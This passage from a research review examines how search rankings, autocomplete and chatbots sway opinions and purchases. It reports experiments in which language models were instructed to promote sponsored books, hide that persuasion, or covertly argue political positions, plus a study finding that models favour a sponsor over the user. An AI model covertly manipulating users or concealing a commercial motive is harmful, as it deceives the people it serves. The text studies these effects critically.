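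People saw the AI as more neutral in Lu and colleagues' experiments and the supposed human in Ballot and colleagues', but in both cases they were more open to the source they considered more neutral. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of chatbots after disappointing experiences and critical news coverage, and that they care more about the source when their health is at stake. Both explanations are plausible. Lu and colleagues used Bard and PaLM 2, which Google has since replaced, and a general belief that machines are neutral might not have lasted through several more years of chatbots.

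People's opinions of a source can also change without changing the effect of its message. In *AI Awareness and Tobacco Policy Messaging Among US Adults*, people who thought an AI had narrated a video rated the speaker 3.25, compared with 3.65 when they thought the narrator was human, but found the video about equally credible and effective. By contrast, Salvi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) report in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* that people who believed their debate opponent was an AI were more likely to move toward its position. This is only a correlation, and being persuaded may have affected whom they thought they were debating.

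Low suspicion is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues point out that AI-written messages rely heavily on facts and evidence, which could be one reason. Readers can assess these without trusting the source, which is the content checking that Sperber and colleagues described. An item's position in a list gives readers no facts or evidence to assess, so misjudging the source's motives could matter more there.

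### When people know the aim

Most of these experiments left the AI's purpose vague, and none mentioned an organisation using it to win people over. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) made the purpose explicit. It asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name an issue that mattered to them, and then imagine contact from a campaign on the opposing side. The campaign would use either a human or an AI chatbot, and aim either to inform or to persuade. The table shows how each change affected ratings on a seven-point scale, with the American result first.

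| Rating | Persuading instead of informing | AI instead of a human |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to freedom of opinion | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| Positive impact | −0.30 / −0.31 | −0.44 / −0.31 |
| Intention to avoid future campaigns | +0.42 / +0.56 | +0.38 / +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |
| Willingness to take part | −0.18* / −0.23 | +0.02* / −0.03* |

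\* Not statistically significant.

People objected to an AI about as much as they objected to persuasion, but apparently for different reasons. A persuasive aim affected how threatened they felt far more than the use of an AI did, while the AI most affected whether they found the contact acceptable and what they thought of the organisation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that this is because people consider a machine inappropriate for political conversation. Yet using an AI did not make people less willing to take part. Nobody in the experiment talked to a campaigner, so the results can't show whose arguments would have worked better.

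The researchers predicted that a persuasive aim and an AI source would each make the other more damaging, but they found no sign of this in either country. In Britain, the two effects partly overlapped for four of the six ratings. People also did not feel significantly less threatened by a persuasive aim when an AI was pursuing it than when a human was. So when people know about an attempt to change their minds, they don't seem to excuse it just because a machine is making it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) similarly reports that warning people about a chatbot's political bias can make it less persuasive.

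This makes the machine heuristic look more like an assumption people make when they have little else to go on than a fixed trust in machines. Lu and colleagues' participants knew only that a message came from ChatGPT or a similar model, and had no obvious reason to think that anyone was using it against them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's participants knew that a campaign they disagreed with had chosen to use the AI. The studies also measured different things, which could explain some of the contrast, but the contrast fits with people's greater outrage at the algorithm from a sexist company, where they also had an organisation to blame.

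### Choosing items instead of writing them

The AI sources in these persuasion experiments all produce sentences, and the researchers usually tell participants that an AI produced them. A ranking system only puts other people's sentences in order, and the person reading them may not think about the system at all. The experiments therefore show what people think of an AI source once they have noticed it. They don't test whether people notice a ranking, and a shopper may go wrong at that earlier stage.

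Asking people about a source's motives may also make them more suspicious. Campbell and Kirmani found that busy customers became more suspicious after a reminder of persuaders' motives, and a question such as "Was this source trying to persuade you?" is such a reminder. Someone who has never wondered about a shop's ranking may give it a high score for persuasive intent when a researcher asks. Ratings like those in Lu and colleagues' experiments are useful for comparing two sources, since everyone answers the same question, but they may overstate how suspicious people are in everyday life.

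Gallegos and colleagues told one group nothing about who wrote the message, which is closer to how people ordinarily read. When asked afterwards, 39 per cent of this group thought a human had written it, 31 per cent thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. They were persuaded about as much as the other participants. This suggests that a reasonable argument can affect readers before they have decided who is behind it, although it doesn't show how they would interpret an unexplained order of items.

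Comparisons between human and algorithmic selection of the same items are more relevant. In Geber and Stahel's social media experiment, crediting a post to a contact or to an algorithm made no difference to people's sense of what others think. In *Are you aware of what you are watching?*, Oh and Park (2022) had 89 people go through the whole process of getting video recommendations from either a machine or a human. Some of the recommended videos were inappropriate, which by Oh and Park's definition includes misinformation. People still had a more positive attitude toward the machine than toward the human.

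On its own, that result looks like the uncritical acceptance that the machine heuristic would produce, but participants who trusted machines highly had a negative attitude toward the recommendations. Oh and Park suggest that algorithm aversion may operate alongside the heuristic. Perhaps the people who expected the most were the most disappointed, as in Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting experiments, where people lost confidence in a model after seeing its mistakes. The study had only 89 participants, so both findings need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

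People also notice a bad video much more easily than a self-interested choice among good ones. Those who dislike an offensive recommendation have judged the item, and perhaps the recommender's competence, but may not have asked whose interests the selection serves. Ballot and colleagues note that early work on the machine heuristic concerned news recommendation systems, and they doubt that the heuristic carries over to chatbots. If they are right, falling trust in chatbots may be a poor guide to how people regard a feed, which they could still trust because they think a machine simply sorts.

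Researchers could test for suspicion without mentioning motives. They could show everyone the same ten news stories in the same order, tell some readers that an editor chose them and others that a program did, both for the same owner, and ask everyone to write down their thoughts as they read. Campbell and Kirmani used suspicious thoughts as one of their measures of persuasion knowledge. Counting how many readers in each group mention the owner's interests unprompted would show whether the editor makes them suspicious and the program doesn't, or whether hardly anyone thinks about the selection in either case.

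## How far do biased rankings and suggestions move people who do not notice them?

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers told people who or what had supposedly written a message, but search pages come without such an explanation. In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments in which they slanted the order of search results about an election without saying so, then counted how many undecided voters changed their choice. They called this influence the search engine manipulation effect. Epstein (2023) reprinted the paper in full in *America's Digital Shield*, as part of testimony to the US Senate.

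The slanted rankings swayed many people who knew nothing about the candidates, but far fewer who knew something about them. Most participants did not remark on the slant. But the experiments don't show that people trusted a ranking more than they would have trusted a person, because one-sided reading could have the same effect whether a person or a ranking system arranged it.

### Thirty results in different orders

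Epstein and Robertson recruited 102 voters in San Diego for each of the first three experiments. To make sure these voters were undecided, the researchers used the 2010 Australian election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, which few Americans had followed. Participants read short biographies of the candidates, rated them and chose one. They then had up to 15 minutes to learn more with Kadoodle, a mock search engine with five pages of six results each, before rating the candidates and choosing again.

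All 30 were real search results that linked to real web pages. Independent observers had rated how far each page favoured either candidate, and the researchers used these ratings to set the order. One group saw the most pro-Gillard pages first and the most pro-Abbott pages last. A second group saw the same list in reverse, and a third saw an order that favoured neither candidate. Everyone had access to the same 30 web pages, but people spent most of their time on the first page of results.

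Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" them, and gave them space to explain. They counted people as aware of the slant only if they answered yes and wrote something that suggested bias. They left the word "bias" out of the question because leading questions produce false alarms.

A quarter of the people who saw a slanted ranking in the first experiment noticed the slant, so the researchers disguised it in later ones. In the second experiment, they swapped the fourth and twenty-seventh results, which put one page favouring the other candidate among the first six. In the third, they swapped the third and twenty-eighth results instead, which put an opposing page higher, where it was more prominent. They then repeated the third experiment online with 2,100 people from all 50 US states.

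The fifth experiment took place during India's 2014 general election, with 2,150 undecided voters. Each group saw rankings favouring Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi, and no group saw a neutral order. The voters rated their familiarity with the candidates at around 8 out of 10, compared with 1.9 in the American online experiment.

### What vote manipulation power measures

Epstein and Robertson's main measure is vote manipulation power, the percentage increase in the number of people choosing the candidate whom the ranking favours:

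vote manipulation power = (number after − number before) / number before

In the online experiment, 1,400 people saw slanted rankings. Of these, 701 chose the favoured candidate before searching and 961 did so afterwards. The candidate gained 37.1 per cent more supporters, which raised their share of the group from 50 to about 69 per cent, or by about 19 percentage points.

| Experiment | Chose the favoured candidate before | After | Shift in percentage points | Vote manipulation power | Noticed the slant |
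|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, undisguised | 31 of 68 | 46 | 22 | 48.4% | 25% |
| San Diego, fourth result swapped | 30 of 68 | 49 | 28 | 63.3% | 15% |
| San Diego, third result swapped | 30 of 68 | 41 | 16 | 36.7% | 0% |
| United States online, third result swapped | 701 of 1,400 | 961 | 19 | 37.1% | 8.6% |
| India | 728 of 2,150 | 805 | 4 | 10.6% | 0.5% |

The measure depends heavily on the favoured candidate's initial support. If the candidate had begun with 10 supporters out of 100 and gained the same 19, vote manipulation power would have been 190 per cent. The measure makes more sense in a two-way race that starts level, where each voter who switches takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so a gain of 19 points creates a lead of about 37.

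Vote manipulation power is also easy to misread. In the 2015 experiments, the net gain was 19 per cent of voters in the online experiment and less than 4 per cent in India. But *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the same series, describes those experiments as shifting the preferences of "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters". The 80 per cent is the vote manipulation power for moderate Republicans, one of many overlapping subgroups that the researchers examined.

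The American effect is large even in percentage points. After searching for about five minutes on average, 70 per cent of the online participants who saw the pro-Gillard ranking said they would vote for her, compared with 54 per cent of those who saw the neutral ranking and 33 per cent of those who saw the pro-Abbott ranking.

The Indian result was much weaker, and Epstein and Robertson's attempt to strengthen it is unconvincing. They report that vote manipulation power rises from 10.6 to 19.8 per cent if they leave out 56 people who moved against the ranking. They argue that a search company could learn which voters would react this way and show them something else. But they identified the 56 only after seeing how they reacted. Leaving out people who moved against a ranking will increase its apparent effect, even if the ranking does nothing.

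This matters for their warnings about elections. They estimate the largest winning margin that a search company could overturn by multiplying the share of voters who are online, the share of online voters who are undecided, and vote manipulation power. If 60 per cent of voters are online, 10 per cent of those are undecided and vote manipulation power is 20 per cent, the margin is 1.2 per cent of the vote. With the vote manipulation power of 10.6 per cent they measured in India, it is about 0.6 per cent. That could still decide an election as close as the Australian one, which had a margin of 0.24 per cent. But the calculation assumes that every undecided voter with internet access sees the slanted results and that the effect lasts until election day.

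### People who noticed the slant

Noticing the slant did not protect people. Among the online participants, vote manipulation power was 45.0 per cent for the 120 who noticed and 36.3 per cent for the 1,280 who didn't. Epstein and Robertson suggest that people trust search rankings so much that they take a slant as confirmation that the favoured candidate is better.

The evidence that noticing makes people more susceptible is weak. The margin of error for the 120 people who noticed runs from 32 to 58 per cent, which includes the figure for everyone else. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign people to notice. Someone who opened six pages praising Gillard had more chance both to spot the pattern and to be impressed by her than someone who opened one. In India, only ten people noticed, too few for a useful comparison.

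The count of participants who noticed the bias is probably too low, as Epstein and Robertson acknowledge. A participant who saw that the top results favoured Gillard, but thought this normal for a search engine and suspected no motive, would have had no reason to say that it bothered her. The experiments can't distinguish her from someone who noticed nothing.

In the 2024 replication, *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein's institute used the same method for three subjects other than elections and did not disguise the slant. The 1,137 participants, who took part in 2016, had all said they held no strong views on the subject.

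| Subject | Familiarity with the arguments, out of 10 | Shift in percentage points | Percentage increase in supporters | Noticed the slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous | 3.1 | 13 | 25.0% | 38.2% |
| Whether fracking is helpful or dangerous | 3.6 for, 4.2 against | 15 | 30.9% | 50.3% |
| Whether people are born gay or choose to be | 7.3 | 10 | 17.8% | 28.6% |

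Half of the people who saw slanted results about fracking noticed the slant, yet the shift was largest on that subject. It was smallest on the subject people knew best. This fits the 2015 online experiment, where vote manipulation power was 38.7 per cent among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3 per cent among those who knew more. Three subjects are too few to establish a pattern, but prior knowledge seems to protect people better than noticing the slant does.

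### Trusting the order or reading from the top

People might adopt the favoured view because they defer to the ranking, as they would to an adviser who said the top page was the best. Or they might read the top pages first, find good arguments there and stop reading.

The 2024 paper favours a version of the first explanation. About 86 per cent of searches are for simple facts, and the right answer almost always appears at the top. Users therefore learn, many times a day, that high results are more accurate, and they apply this lesson to questions such as whether fracking is safe, where no page is simply correct. Sperber and colleagues suggested more generally that people rely on search engines because they have seen them succeed.

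*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) supports part of this account. It used eye-tracking cameras to record where students looked on Google's results pages, and also recorded which links they chose. According to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell U Study Reveals Students Trust in Google* (2007), 22 undergraduates each answered ten questions. For some students the researchers swapped the first two results, and for others they reversed the order of the first ten. The top link still got the most clicks. Students who saw worse rankings examined the page more carefully but were less successful than the others.

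Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment in 2016 with 25 German students (*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*). Google's top result received up to 80 per cent of first clicks in its normal place, about 55 per cent when it was second, and about half when the list was reversed and it came last. Position had more influence than relevance on what the students looked at, but relevance had much more influence on what they clicked. Students spent 37.6 seconds on the results page when the list was reversed, compared with 16.5 seconds when it was in its normal order.

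Most of these students were studying library science or related subjects, so they may have been unusually good at searching. Their behaviour does show that people can check a ranking when it fails visibly. Someone looking for a zoo's home page knows at once that the first link is wrong, but someone reading about Gillard and Abbott finds relevant pages wherever she looks, so she has no similar sign that anything is wrong with the order.

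Position can also influence people who place no trust in whoever chose it. Epstein and Robertson cite research in which the candidate listed first on a ballot gained votes, although few voters would regard ballot order as a recommendation. Researchers could test how much trust adds by telling some searchers that their results are in random order. If these searchers still opened mostly the top links, habit or convenience would explain much of the behaviour.

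Epstein and Robertson's first page of results was almost entirely one-sided, so their experiments can't show whether people gave more weight to higher-ranked results or just read more results from one side. Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these possibilities in *This Is Not What We Ordered*. They gave 364 people with mild opinions a single page of ten results on one of five subjects, such as whether zoos should exist. Every page had five results in favour and five against, and the most slanted version put all five from one side first. Participants had to spend at least two minutes on the page, to encourage them to look beyond the top few links.

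Seventy per cent of participants changed their opinion by at least one point on a seven-point scale. The average size of the change did not differ significantly between the more and less slanted lists. In a further analysis, the data were about 8.6 times more likely if the slant made no difference to the size of the change than if it did.

This result is weaker evidence against the search engine manipulation effect than it looks, because the main test measured the size of each change in opinion but not its direction. Suppose a mixed list moves half its readers one point toward keeping zoos and the other half one point away, while a slanted list moves all its readers one point toward keeping them. The average size of the change is one point for both lists, but only the slanted list has changed the average opinion.

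In an unplanned comparison, Draws and colleagues looked at the direction of opinion change and found signs of an effect. With the most slanted lists, people who saw the supportive results first moved an average of 0.50 points toward support, while people who saw them last moved an average of 0.17 points away. On average, 74 per cent of the pages the first group opened were supportive, compared with 32 per cent for the second group.

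The ranking seems to have changed people's minds mostly by affecting which pages they opened. Participants moved further toward support when more of the pages they opened were supportive, with a correlation of 0.34. Among the 77 people who read equally from both sides, the order made no detectable difference. This group was small and its members chose their own reading, so people may still give higher-ranked pages a little extra weight.

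If so, the size of the shift is weak evidence about whether people are gullible. Someone who knows nothing about Gillard and reads five pages praising her has some reason to think better of her. The reader's mistake is to treat the five pages as a fair sample, which could also happen with a stack of articles from a librarian.

### One search about a distant election

The large American shifts come from conditions that favour a large effect. The participants were undecided, had hardly heard of the candidates, and could learn about them only from a short biography and Kadoodle. In a real campaign, voters also see advertisements and news reports and hear their friends' opinions. Although rival candidates can't answer a slanted ranking as they can answer an advertisement, as Epstein and Robertson argue, they can still reach voters in other ways.

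The researchers also call the effect of Fox News small compared with theirs, citing an estimate that it moved between 0.4 and 0.7 per cent of votes to conservative candidates in 2000. But that estimate concerns votes cast in a real election by people with many other influences, whereas the 37 per cent concerns what undecided people said immediately after one search about another country's politics.

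None of the experiments in 2015 or 2024 tested whether the new opinions lasted. They might have faded within hours, as Epstein and Robertson acknowledge. But real users search repeatedly, and *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, another paper in the series, reports that repeated exposure to similarly slanted content can cause increasingly large shifts. This suggests a single session could understate the effect of a ranking that stays slanted for months, although real voters would also hear from the other side between searches.

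### Suggestions that finish a sentence

Ranking affects what people read, but software can also influence what they write. Email programs and word processors now offer to complete users' sentences. The suggestion appears in the user's own text, where it looks even less like a message from someone else than a search result does.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on the language model GPT-3, which suggested a continuation in grey whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. They could accept it word by word or ignore it. The software added a hidden instruction to each request for a continuation, telling the model to explain why social media was good or, for another group,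 why it was bad.

People who wrote alone argued that social media was good in 28 per cent of their sentences and bad in 38 per cent. The favourable assistant made people about twice as likely to argue that it was good, and the critical assistant made them about twice as likely to argue that it was bad. Convenience explained some of this, since the effect was largest among people who finished quickly. But the effect was still substantial among those who took four to six minutes, and participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion.

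Their opinions moved too, though less. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. Each assistant moved opinion by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Few people thought the suggestions were slanted. Only 10 per cent of those who already agreed with the assistant denied that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it. Content vigilance would produce this difference, since people notice a claim more easily when it conflicts with what they believe. The figures are rough, because a person might consider a suggestion reasonable but not balanced, and because participants reported their earlier opinions only at the end, when the assistant had already influenced their answers slightly.

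Jakesch and colleagues doubt that good arguments explain the whole effect. Arguments should have won people over gradually, but the posts leaned toward the assistant's view from the first sentence. The researchers suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from what they have just written. But the group without an assistant saw no arguments, so the experiment can't separate the effect of writing with suggestions from that of reading extra arguments. In AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), team member Mor Naaman gives a simpler reason why users didn't feel influenced: "The process of co-writing doesn’t really feel like I’m being persuaded".

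The effect extends to other subjects. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues. Participants' opinions again moved toward the assistant's position, and most were unaware that its suggestions were biased.

According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, people's opinions moved just as much when researchers told them about the AI's bias before or after the writing task. Williams-Ceci says this surprised the team because similar warnings have protected people against misinformation. In a 2017 experiment on slanted search results, cited by Draws and colleagues, alerts did reduce the effect, and people who saw them looked at more results. Warnings may work better in search partly because a searcher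 can go to the next page for another view, while a writer gets only the next suggestion from the same assistant.

### Crediting the same order to different sources

Neither line of research included a human who tried to influence people in the same way. Epstein and Robertson compared one ranking with another, and Jakesch and colleagues compared having an assistant with having none.

To test whether people are less vigilant toward software, researchers could show everyone the same 30 search results, ranked to favor Gillard. They would tell one group that a member of Gillard's campaign had arranged the list, tell a second that a search company had, and tell a third nothing. To separate the effect of motive from that of source, they would also have to tell a fourth group that a person with no stake in the election had arranged it, and a fifth that a company that openly supports Gillard had.

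Each group would also need a counterpart with a neutral ranking. Mentioning a campaigner might lower people's opinion of Gillard whatever order they saw, and only a comparison with the neutral ranking would show this. The researchers should record which pages people open, because a suspicious reader could skip the top links or read them and discount their content.

The test would have to be large. Suppose the unexplained list raised Gillard's support from 50 to 69 per cent, while the campaigner's list raised it only to 60. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 440 people in each group to detect that difference reliably. Each group would be several times larger than the whole sample in one of Epstein and Robertson's San Diego experiments.

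If people discounted the campaigner's list and the openly partisan company's list equally, but not the unexplained one, the problem would be that nothing on an ordinary results page reminds them of a motive. If they discounted only the campaigner's list, they would be less vigilant toward software than toward a person. If all three lists moved them equally, they would be failing to allow for selective evidence, regardless of who selected it.

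## Is a silent ranking more persuasive than a system that talks?

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared moving particular books up a list with having a chatbot recommend them in conversation, using the same catalogue for both. The ranking barely changed what people chose, while the chatbot changed far more choices. This was despite more people noticing the chatbot's persuasion than the ranking, which almost nobody detected. The strength of a silent ranking probably depends on what it ranks, so this result doesn't show that silent rankings are always weak.

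### Five ways to promote a book

The two experiments, in January and February 2026, involved 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each person picked a book to keep from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. From the books each person saw, the software chose a random fifth to be "sponsored" and promoted them. Someone unaffected by the promotion would therefore choose a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

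Some participants used a search page that showed ten results at a time, with two sponsored books always at the top. The others asked a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it found five matching books, one of them sponsored.

Some chatbot users saw the sponsored book listed first, with the same neutral description style as the other books. For others, the researchers instructed the model to persuade users to choose the sponsored book. They also tested this persuasion with a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and put "Sponsored" labels on them, and separately with an instruction for the model to hide what it was doing.

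Afterwards, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotion and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Anyone who perceived no bias scored zero. Each row of the table covers about 400 people.

| How the system promoted books | Chose a sponsored book | Perceived any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
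| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

The search page's 22.4 per cent is not significantly above chance or significantly different from the result for the chatbot that only put sponsored books first, so a conversational format made little difference by itself. The large increase came when the researchers instructed the models to persuade, and it was similar for all five.

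### What people noticed

About 12 per cent of search users perceived bias, but they seem to have had little more than a hunch, since only 24 per cent of the books they named were sponsored, roughly what guessing would produce. People who perceived bias in the openly persuasive chatbot usually knew which book it was promoting, and 80 per cent of the books they named were sponsored.

This fits the idea, drawn from Sperber and colleagues' theory, that people check what someone tells them but not the order in which things appear. Putting a book first was as hard to detect in a conversation as on a search page, and detection rose only when the chatbot argued for the book. But arguing for a book was also a much larger change than putting it first, since descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer than the others. People may have noticed the persuasion for that reason alone.

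Users detected bias more often with the chatbot, but that did not mean it influenced fewer people without their noticing. At least 39 per cent of the persuasive chatbot's users chose a sponsored book and perceived no bias. This minimum assumes that everyone who perceived bias also chose a sponsored book. On the search page, at most 22 per cent chose one without perceiving bias, and most of them would probably have chosen the same books anyway.

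Telling the model to hide its persuasion roughly halved both the effect of the persuasion and people's accuracy in detecting it. The share of people choosing sponsored books fell from 41 to 21 percentage points above chance, and detection accuracy fell from 17.9 to 9.5 per cent. The model hid its persuasion partly by describing the other books more fully and relating the sponsored ones to the user's tastes less often.

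The warning and labels made persuasion easier to detect without clearly weakening it. They lowered the share of people choosing sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from a 15.2-point drop to a 3.8-point rise. Six in ten people still said they noticed no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them to the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have thought that promotion isn't bias if the shop discloses it.

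The persuasive chatbot praised nearly every sponsored book, but the tactics most closely associated with people choosing those books were adding caveats about the other books and giving them flat, minimal descriptions. The researchers didn't control these tactics, so something else about the conversations could explain the link. If the tactics did cause the choices, a shopper could check every claim about the recommended book and still miss much of what influenced her. Disparaging the alternatives also resembles ranking, which makes some items less prominent to promote others.

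### Giving up the book

After choosing, participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had created real conviction. Another explanation is that the sponsored books were probably about as good as the others, since they were picked at random from lists of readers' favourites and matched what the person had asked for. A real shop might promote whatever earns it most, which could leave customers worse off.

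The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again. Among users of the persuasive chatbot, 26 people switched from their book to the dollar and five switched from the dollar to the book, which lowered the share keeping a book by 5.2 percentage points. The share fell by about the same amount with both variations of this chatbot, and by 3.2 points with the chatbot that only put sponsored books first. On the search page it fell by 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

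Salvi and colleagues suggest that the trust people develop in conversation is especially fragile once they learn of a commercial motive. But search users had less to regret, since fewer than a quarter of them had chosen a sponsored book. The fairest comparison is with the chatbot that only put sponsored books first, because a similar share of its users chose one. The two groups' declines differ by only 2 points, which is within the margin of error. So the experiment doesn't establish that people resent a chatbot's influence more than a ranking's.

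### Why this ranking did so little

Salvi and colleagues tested a mild form of ranking. It could move a book up by at most nine places, and never to an earlier page. The other eight books stayed on the same page, with descriptions that readers could compare with their own tastes.

By contrast, the experiments that found the search engine manipulation effect used one-sided rankings of pages full of arguments. Moving a page up affected which arguments people read, whereas moving a book up a list gives a reader no new reason to want it.

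The amount of information people receive seems to strongly affect how persuaded they are. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations in which AI systems or people, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, tried to persuade someone. The AI systems were more persuasive than the experts, mainly because they could supply more information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length.

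A ranking can determine whose information people read, even though it supplies none of its own. It might therefore have much more influence when it sorts news articles or political posts than when it sorts novels. Nobody has yet compared a heavily slanted search page with a persuasive chatbot on the same question, so the page could be just as persuasive.

### Earlier chatbots with something to sell

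Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, had 528 people in Britain talk to a shopping assistant based on GPT-4 about two novels by Haruki Murakami. The assistant had instructions to favour *Norwegian Wood* for some participants and *Kafka on the Shore* for others. In one conversation, a man said he liked fantasy and crime novels. The assistant said that *Kafka on the Shore* was closer to his taste, but then praised trying something new and recommended *Norwegian Wood*.

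Reversing the direction of the steering would have changed the choice of about 36 per cent of participants. This figure compares steering one way with steering the other, so if both were equally strong, each would shift choices by about 18 points from a neutral conversation. Salvi and colleagues' persuasive chatbot moved choices 41 points above chance, but the studies' designs differ too much to tell whether newer models explain the difference.

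Far more people noticed the steering in the earlier experiment. About 61 per cent recognised that the assistant was trying to influence them, and nearly all of those knew which book it favoured. But Werner and colleagues had told participants that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, and offered them a bonus for answering correctly. The favoured book was also easier to spot because there were only two. The assistant still influenced the people who noticed the steering, though perhaps a little less than it influenced the rest.

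Werner and colleagues argued that rankings can't persuade in this way because they can't adapt their reasons to the customer or respond when she hesitates. Their experiment did not include a ranking, so of the two studies, only Salvi and colleagues' comparison tests the claim.

People can also see a recommendation without recognising that someone paid for it. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people used a chatbot for about half an hour on everyday tasks such as planning meals and drafting cover letters. Some used a version without advertisements, while others used one that worked products into its answers, with or without a small "Sponsored" link. In one case, the chatbot mentioned the design platform Canva in a teacher's cover letter.

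In the groups shown advertisements, between 67 and 88 per cent of people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One said, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions." About half of those who received the "Sponsored" link did not notice it, and some people mistook the advertisers' links for references. When the chatbot used the more capable of two models, people rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without advertisements.

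In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, a later article about this research, Tang and Shin (2026) write that the hidden advertisements influenced people's product choices. But the experiment recorded what people said about being influenced, not what they bought, so it is better evidence about detection than about how persuasive the ads were.

Advertising has since reached widely used AI products. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended it to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing it in ChatGPT in January 2026. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) describes how ChatGPT's advertisements appear on its free and low-cost plans. Tang and Shin report that OpenAI has promised not to let advertisements alter the chatbot's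 replies. If OpenAI keeps this promise, its advertising is closer to placing a sponsored book first than to having a chatbot argue for the book.

Models will often go further when an operator wants them to. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the models tested put the company's interests ahead of the user's in many situations where the two conflicted. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product 83 per cent of the time, although it cost almost twice as much as the alternative.

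### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Shopping experiments measure one choice in one session, but people use the same chatbot for months. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers secretly changed the assistant for some of the voters. For the next eight weeks, it argued against each voter's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.

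The other participants kept the unmodified assistant. At the end of the eight weeks, some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a specific proposal, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Margin of error for that shift, in percentage points | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
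| Increase in the belief that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The open conversation was about ten times as persuasive as the hidden argument and about twelve times as obvious. As in the book experiments, people noticed the stronger influence more easily, but noticing it did not cancel its effect.

Many people assigned to receive the hidden argument about basic income never encountered it. Five weeks in, only a third had encountered the subject, so the researchers gave everyone an economics news story and suggested topics to discuss. Even then, 40 per cent of those assigned never encountered it. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, typically in 54 words, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive conversation.

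Missed exposure explains only part of the difference. Velez and colleagues estimate that hidden argument moved the people it reached by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. They suggest that a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument.

Timing may explain some of the remaining difference. Participants gave their opinions immediately after the open conversation, whereas the last hidden argument might have come weeks earlier. Among people who had a suitable conversation within a day of the final survey, the effect of being assigned to hidden argument was 0.099 standard deviations, nearly three times the overall figure. These people differed from the rest in what they talked about, so this comparison is only suggestive. But in another test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a slanted chatbot, and an initial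 effect of 0.168 standard deviations shrank to 0.101 after three weeks.

### What repetition could add

Repeated exposure can mean influencing more people or influencing the same person more often. Reaching more people can make up for a weak effect. Salvi and colleagues' data can't confirm that the search page raised the share of people choosing sponsored books by 2.4 points. If it did, the page would need to handle about 17 times as many purchases as the persuasive chatbot to produce as many extra sales. A shop's ranking may well handle that many, because it affects everyone who searches, while only some customers consult a chatbot.

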